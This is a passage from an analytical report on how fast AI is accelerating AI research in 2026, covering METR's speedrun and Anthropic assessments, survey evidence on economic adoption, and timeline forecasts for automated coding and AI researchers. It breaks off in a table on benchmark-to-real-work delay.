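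METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard, on fixed hardware, as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two of the most prolific contestants told METR that six of their records took an average of 24 hours each and together cut the time by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI judge's estimates and concluded that each 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

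It then let six models work alone on a record from March 2026, each with 32 graphics processors and up to $10,000 over five days.

- Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, for an expenditure horizon of $3,300.
- GPT-5.5 managed about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300.
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived re-testing.

The agents typically made quick gains and then stalled. METR models this as apple-picking in which agents can reach only the low branches, so little is left for a second run. People are slower at first but keep finding improvements at about the same cost, at least over the range METR studied.

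At the expenditure horizon, a company gains nothing by choosing the agent, since a person would get as far on the same budget. The saving is largest at a lower level of spending, where the next dollar buys as much progress from a person as from the agent. METR notes that this level can be well below the horizon.

The horizon also depends on the assumed price of human progress. At $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and at $10,000 it is $14,400. METR suspects that it undercounted human effort, because one contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking that METR didn't attribute to any record. Correcting for that would lengthen the horizons. The speedrun's maintainer, who described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", would merge changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes would shorten the horizons.

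The $3,300 is equivalent to 22 hours of human labour, but that figure is hard to compare with a time horizon because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs. This was partly because METR gave the agents constant access to so much hardware, whereas the human contributors said they were limited by a lack of ideas rather than computing power.

METR valued the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, so a horizon of $3,300 is small. It concluded that agents working alone had had minimal effect on progress there. Two newer generations of models have come out since. The test also left out people working with agents, which is how most research now happens. The measure will also stop working once agents match or outperform people at every budget, because the two curves will then never cross.

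### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI speeds up research, new results should arrive faster. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), using public records in three fields. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR audited what it could.

The clearest rise is in security flaws. The table converts METR's counts for part of 2026 into a yearly pace.

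| Source of reported flaws | 2025 | 2026 so far | Pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36, to 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39, to 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, to 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927, to 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The number of serious flaws has generally risen less than the number of minor ones, and the number that attackers are known to exploit has risen least. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws but 10% more exploited ones in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Attackers can begin exploiting a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so the gap may close.

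The monthly number of new combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but preprints are a weak proxy for discoveries. METR found three problems on five well-known lists of open math problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which it considered weak evidence of acceleration.

METR found no clear change in the rate of improvement across seven optimisation problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish gains about 50 rating points a year. One patch has been credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.

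Two of these entries are already out of date. METR had listed the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size, as showing no acceleration. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the record by a total of 0.0024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated result that lowered it from about 2.37 to exactly 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. In November, AI also solved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of METR's five lists.

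METR offered several reasons why fields might differ. People may have spent more on hunting for security flaws, or AI may be better suited to that work. AI companies may also keep improvements to their own algorithms private, in which case public records would not show the acceleration that matters most for forecasting AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR was not paid, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

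METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

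With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Much also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, you could argue there was one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

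METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding against weak-link models.

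METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question either.

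In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

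The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing stated that the company "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it, though she hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had passed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

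All of this progress is on tasks with clear answers, the kind that time horizons measure, so it doesn't reflect research judgement either. It can still be used to check Kwa's calculation. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise to 1.9 times, AI alone makes research about 1.7 times as fast, close to his 1.77. But if the all-developer figure of 1.4 is more accurate, the same share gives 1.3, which is what Rush's discounts imply.

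## How long organisations and economies take to adopt

An AI company can give a new model to its own staff as soon as the model works. Other organisations take longer, and survey estimates of their progress vary. Allen (2026) compares US figures for late 2025, including 12%, 18%, 41% and 78%, in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. All four can be right because they measure different things and different stages of adoption.

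### Access, any use, regular use and redesigned work

Workers have access to a tool when they could use it at work. Any use means they have tried it for their job, and regular use means they rely on it daily or weekly. Work is redesigned when the organisation changes who does what and in what order because of the tool.

The last stage can matter most. In the invoice example, an agent sped up delivery only slightly until the company also shortened its queues.

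| Stage | Closest American measure, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employees whose firm has adopted AI, according to executives | 78% |
| Any use | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Regular use | Workers who used it daily in the previous week | 12% |
| Redesigned work | No direct measure | Unknown |

Only 18% of firms use AI, because most firms are tiny. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI the most. They make up only 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of the workforce.

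The adoption lag for much the same technology differs by stage. The next table shows the time from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 until each measure reaches 30%. The figures for firms come from the Census Bureau and include other kinds of AI.

| Measure | When it reached 30% | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | By November 2024 | 2 years at most |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | By February 2026 | 3.2 years at most |
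| All firms | Not by October 2026 (about 25%) | More than 3.8 years |
| Workers who use generative AI daily | Not by November 2025 (12%) | More than 3 years |

Daily use grew by 32%, or 2.9 percentage points, in the year to November 2025. If it kept growing by 32% a year, it would reach 31% in spring 2029, nearly four and a half years after any use was at that level in November 2024. If it instead kept gaining 2.9 points a year, the gap would be about seven and a half years.

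Employers seem to affect regular use of chatbots proportionally more than first use. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect most, such as accountants, teachers and software developers. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. Some of this difference may arise because employers invest where chatbots are most useful.

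### Electric motors and falling lags

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) makes the best-known historical case that economies adopt new technology slowly. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, four decades after the first stations opened.

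Factory layout caused most of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and build on one floor. That required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. Rinehart (2026) retold this history in testimony to the US Senate and put the turning point after 1914 to 1917, when looser regulation let manufacturers experiment.

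Adoption lags have shortened over time. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 how long 15 technologies took to reach each of 166 countries. The average lag was about 45 years after invention, but it ranged from around 120 years for steam and motor ships to less than ten for the internet. Lags began shortening long before computers, so using electrification's forty years as a direct guide to AI probably overestimates how long adoption will take.

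However, Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology arrives in a country, which is closer to when people gain access to it than to when they redesign work around it. Later research by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had caught up with rich ones on arrival dates but fallen further behind in how intensively they used the technology. Faster arrival therefore doesn't guarantee that the later stages speed up.

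### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 why a useful technology can at first seem to lower productivity. Firms have to retrain people, reorganise work and build new software around it. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly don't count what it produces, because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore dips, then rises when the investment pays off, forming a J-shaped curve.

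Suppose a company with 100 employees sells 100 units of output a year. For a year, ten employees reorganise the work around AI agents instead of doing their usual jobs, and sales fall to 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees built something of lasting value. If the company later sells 115 units with the same staff, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point. The real improvement on the starting point is 15%, and part of that is a return on the year of reorganisation.

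When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

A weakness of the argument is that flat statistics are consistent with both a useless technology and one in the early part of a J-curve. To tell them apart, economists need evidence of the hidden investment. Humlum and Vestergaard found some evidence of it in Denmark, where most employers in the exposed occupations had begun chatbot initiatives. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% of users in other workplaces.

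### Business surveys in 2026

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. When it started, in September 2023, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Until November 2025 the question covered only "producing goods or services". The Bureau then widened it to any business function, and the share among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces these changes and shows that the share among large firms had reached 40.7% by October.

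*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of firms of all sizes using AI at 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. At that pace the share doubles in about 21 months, while METR's time horizons double in 3.6 months. The two rates measure very different things, but they mean that the gap between what the best models can do and what most firms use is growing.

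Firms have recently predicted their own AI adoption well, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study described by TechInformed. In late 2025, over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected growth of over a quarter and achieved 14%.

European statistics offices usually leave out the smallest firms, so the adoption rates they report are higher. The German figures below come from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the Finnish figures from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The British figures come from *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026), a summary of official data by the law firm CMS. The Eurostat series is available on the EU's portal, data.europa.eu.

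| Place | Earlier share of firms | Latest share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 7.7% (2021) | 20.0% (2025) |
| Germany, 10 or more employees | 26% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| Finland | 38% (2025) | 55% (2026) |
| United Kingdom, 10 or more employees | 12% (late 2023) | 35% (mid-2026) |

The number of firms using AI has grown much faster than the extent of their use. British firms use about as many kinds of AI technology as they did in 2023. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of US firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports an EU survey of small and mid-sized firms in which 42% used AI or automated management tools. Most of these described their use as limited and experimental,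 and only 2% of firms fully automated decisions.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with two that are far higher. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey say their organisation uses AI regularly in at least one function, and 55.9% of the customers of the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and Ramp's data show only that a firm has bought access.

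*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% actively used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

These answers are consistent. If everyone at a firm used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and did twice as much in those hours, output would rise by less than 4%, which many executives wouldn't notice. The executives did expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is small compared with the gains for individual developers in the section on human hours.

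### Jobs and hours

Administrative records are better evidence than executives' impressions. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish data on pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result held for daily users and for people who reported large time savings.

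One reason is that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, so their recorded hours stayed the same. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people switched to change the average.

Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had documented a decline in jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Their data end before coding agents became common, so they provide little evidence about the effect of models with horizons of many hours.

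Newer American evidence also shows little overall change. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had increased their employment, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. But about four fifths of firms weren't using AI, which accounts for most of the last figure. If only users reported a change, roughly one user in four did, with increases and decreases about equally common.

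*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched Ramp's payment records with employment data for 21,559 American firms. The firms that spent most on AI grew their workforce by roughly 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Light spenders showed no significant change. Firms about to expand may spend more on everything, including AI, so AI didn't necessarily cause the growth. Kharazian works for Ramp, which has an interest in the result.

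### Productivity across the economy

American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995 to 2004, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026). The economist Jason Furman put average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1% a year, as reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Yicai article.

Economists disagree about how much of this comes from AI. Brynjolfsson is the most optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the United States is moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes his bet with the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.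 If Furman's 2.1% is right, Brynjolfsson would win with growth of about 1.2% a year from mid-2026.

Winning the bet wouldn't settle whether AI was the cause. In July Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. At 2.1% a year, productivity has grown by about 14% over that time, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with data mostly to June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged the effect small so far and thought that the recent pickup had started before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* goes further, finding that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustment for the business cycle.

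In his latest assessment, from November, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of building data centres (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). He estimates that construction alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom that came with it, the gain is about 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. He sees signs that AI is also raising productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

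Companies' spending on AI can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. A forecaster checking whether long time horizons are affecting the economy should leave that spending out.

Furman's explanation for the small effect fits the J-curve. He says some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI and have so far got less output per hour, most haven't seriously started, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. He expects productivity growth to rise to about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some in Silicon Valley predict.

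Official figures may also miss some of the benefit because, as RAND notes, GDP largely leaves out the value people get from free digital services, including chatbots. This omission can explain why consumers gain more than the statistics show, but it is less relevant to companies that use AI to produce things they sell.

### Faster uptake by individuals

According to Allen, about half of Americans used generative AI outside work by November 2025, only three years after ChatGPT's launch. This personal use did not require anyone to approve a purchase, connect the tool to a company's records or retrain a department.

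Software developers have also adopted AI quickly. By late 2025, many of the developers METR approached for its second trial refused to do half their work without AI. In Finland, 96% of enterprises in the information and communications services industry used AI in spring 2026, compared with 55% of all enterprises. Developers can usually try an agent on their own code within minutes, and tests quickly show whether the result works.

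AI laboratories adopt AI even faster, as the growth in agent run time at OpenAI shows. They adopt it for their own research with almost no delay.

### The case that diffusion will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They don't dispute that AI could transform the economy, but Narayanan says in slides with the same title that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Their case depends on four premises.

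In the summary of their account in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, the three steps are invention (building a better language model), innovation (turning it into a legal research tool) and diffusion (getting law firms to use that tool widely). They regard most progress in generative AI so far as invention. The survey evidence on shallow use supports this view, although the steps are harder to separate for coding agents, which developers can use soon after a model's release.

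Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of the essay, argues that benchmarks measure the wrong work, because the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complicated work that professionals do. Both the lower success rates on delegated work at OpenAI and METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement fit this premise.

**Safety-critical work needs evidence before deployment.** An agent that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to draft an advertisement but not to choose a drug dose. Hospitals, airlines and courts need evidence about rare failures, which takes time to collect however capable the model is. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts this as a good point but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

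**People and institutions change slowly.** Firms have to change jobs, contracts and chains of responsibility, and regulators have to write rules. The claim that change will take decades depends mostly on this premise, which is modelled on David's factories.

Radiology illustrates the last two. Prospect, a British magazine, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The clinic got access to AI and put it to use quickly, but it still needed radiologists. Because those models mostly do narrow tasks, the case is weaker evidence about agents that could take on a radiologist's other work.

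### The reply that agents lower the cost of adoption

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can do some of the work of fitting itself into a company, such as connecting old databases, rewriting procedures and answering employees' questions about the new system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that companies would eventually add agents much as they add remote employees, with the same accounts and software, and so skip much of the integration that weaker models need.

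How much agents speed up adoption depends on how much of the time goes into work they can shorten. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce a system: 8 to connect it to patient records, 4 to train staff and 12 to show regulators that it is safe. If agents cut the connection work to one month, the project takes 17 months, or 1.4 times as fast. A small software company might need two months for connections and one for training. If agents cut its connection work to a week, the project takes about 1.25 months, or 2.4 times as fast. These durations are invented, but the calculation is the same as for the invoice feature.

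Aschenbrenner's version also needs agents that can operate ordinary software as a person does. METR's time horizons for such screen-based work are far shorter than for coding, so agents could handle long coding tasks well before they could do general office work. His argument implies that the economic effects could arrive late and then quickly, which is consistent with the modest effects measured so far.

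New firms offer another way around slow reorganisation, because they have no old procedures to change. Allen notes that research has found younger firms to be active users of AI, and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. A firm that uses AI agents from the start can win customers from one that reorganises slowly, though finding those customers still takes time. This hardly applies where firms need a licence or a hospital network to compete.

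In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman argued that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his former office, the Council of Economic Advisers, did with 35. Many former colleagues objected. He separates whether AI could replace those people from whether it should, and an institution may take years to settle the second question even if the first is easy to answer.

Even the technology investor Marc Andreessen, an optimist about AI, warned at a Federal Reserve conference in November that regulation could limit its economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect regulation to have this effect, though they wouldn't necessarily regret it.

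The dispute is over which step takes longest. Better agents can shorten technical work, but a longer time horizon does little to speed up a decision that somebody else has to make, such as a regulator's approval.

### Which sectors and risks each argument covers

| Setting | What mainly limits adoption | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Computing power and researchers' attention | Fast adoption |
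| Software firms | Review and release | Fast use, slower redesign |
| Finance and professional services | Reorganisation, confidentiality and liability | Mixed |
| Hospitals, aviation and courts | Proof of safety, and law | Slow diffusion |

Sector averages can hide this pattern. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The survey counts a clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that lets AI read scans, so the figure doesn't show that clinical decisions are changing quickly.

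Slow diffusion is most reassuring about mass unemployment, because large job losses would require many employers to redesign their work. It also gives some protection against accidents in hospitals or power grids, but only if these institutions wait for proof before adopting AI. Narayanan's slides list hasty adoption as a danger, which implies that he doesn't take their caution for granted.

The argument is much less reassuring about faster AI research. A handful of laboratories can speed up their own work while the rest of the economy barely changes, and any risk from rapidly improving models would come through those laboratories first. This speedup would hardly show up in the surveys in this section.

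Misuse also avoids some of these delays, since a criminal group needs no regulator's approval. Attackers can even benefit from other organisations' slowness, because companies that take months to install a security fix stay exposed for longer when AI helps attackers find the flaw sooner. So far, though, known attacks have risen much less than reported flaws.

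## Converting time horizons into forecast dates

To turn a time horizon into a date, forecasters choose a target horizon and count the doublings that remain:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR's 2025 paper used a target horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Reaching it from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 takes 7.4 doublings, which at seven months each gives mid-2029. The paper's own trend line gave 2030, according to a January 2026 note by Kwa for METR. With the November 2026 figures, a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives September 2027.

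Even forecasts for a few months ahead have changed a lot. In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is far closer to her January forecast, though it comes from a new set of tasks and covers only public models.

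The formula also doesn't determine which horizon matters. One month is a round number, and forecasters who want to predict an event need a reason to link that event to a particular horizon.

### The AI Futures Project's required horizon

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its 33-parameter model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be.

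AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the main inputs for converting time horizons into forecast dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his median for the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5.

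Kokotajlo's target of one working year, about 2,000 hours, was 10.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches the target in autumn 2029. His median forecast was mid-2028, earlier because his full model also allows for horizons growing faster than exponentially and for AI speeding up AI research.

Requiring a one-year horizon leaves room for the gap between benchmarks and real work, though a year seems long for work that programmers do in days. If Naam's ratio of 33 between the two were right, a 2,000-hour benchmark horizon would correspond to about 60 hours of delegated work. Adding a separate delay for that gap to this forecast may therefore count it twice.

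The earlier "benchmarks-and-gaps" model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when AI would master a benchmark, then added time for the skills the benchmark left out. For a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2028 by this method (80% interval 2025 to beyond 2050) and 2027 by extending time horizons (2025 to 2039). A month later, revised versions gave medians of 2030 and 2029 respectively. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), rebuilt and published that December, shifted the median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years from the April forecast, mostly because it modelled AI's effect on research differently.

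### Uplift instead of hours

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer trusted time horizons as its main anchor. It wasn't clear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. The project gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple version of this method has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's medians were:

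- Uplift is now 2.
- The excess over 1 doubles every 5 months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, so the milestone arrives 21 months later, in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
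| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

The last two values are the ends of the range Kokotajlo took from METR's second developer trial, which METR thinks understates the gain. The faster doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate their uplift. If that error is constant, the doubling time is still roughly right, but if it has grown because staff became more enthusiastic as the tools improved, the trend is too steep.

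A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the project team acknowledges that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

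Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these forecasts for the automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

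### The November 2026 update

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At this milestone, which is more demanding than the automated coder, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

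The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, and the median date in those was February 2027. Several simpler methods gave later dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
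|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend uplift as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

None of these simpler methods starts from a time horizon, but they all rely heavily on data about one company. Filtering the simulations on the smaller speed-up that METR found across all developers would give later dates.

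Another weakness of filtering is that the surviving simulations keep any error in the model, and a model that gives an observation a probability below 4% may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. As recently as August, Lifland had put the easier milestone in 2030, so the uncertainty about these dates is probably wider than any one published interval.

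### Kwa's model without time horizons

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Kwa, forecasts AI R&D automation with eight parameters. It leaves out time horizons because the AI Futures model is so sensitive to how much faster than exponentially they are assumed to grow. Changing that assumption alone moved the AI Futures model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

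Kwa's model predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*, with two equations:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

*S* is software efficiency, the capability developers get from each unit of computing power. *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining fraction, 1 − *f*, so each of those tasks gets more labour. The exponents α and ζ set the weights of labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, *E* is the level of *C* × *S* at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* controls how fast automation increases as AI improves.

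Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so their product was growing 13-fold a year. If AI starts at the middle of that range of tasks and 1/*v* is 2.85, the midpoint of Kwa's range for it, the product must grow about two million-fold to reach 99% automation. At a steady 13-fold a year, that takes until September 2031. With 1/*v* at 1.5 or 4.2, the ends of its range, the date is early 2029 or spring 2034.

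The full model adds the speed-up from automation and a slowdown in hiring and computing power after 2029, and its median date is 2032. Dates after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Kwa thinks any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or someone slows it.

He calls the inputs educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact year. Some of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. For example, he assumes that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce human work, although his own July estimate from Anthropic's code suggested that it partly can.

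METR's November figures are also hard to reconcile with the model. Labour has an exponent of at most 0.35, so a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI would require AI to do at least 78% of research tasks. The model reaches that share by November 2026 only with the fastest values in Kwa's ranges. So either the 2032 median is too late or the 1.7-fold speed-up is too high.

### A constant ratio delays the date

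Suppose benchmark horizons are *k* times as long as horizons on real work, and the ratio stays the same. Real work then reaches a given horizon when the benchmark reaches *k* times that horizon, so:

delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

| Ratio k | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
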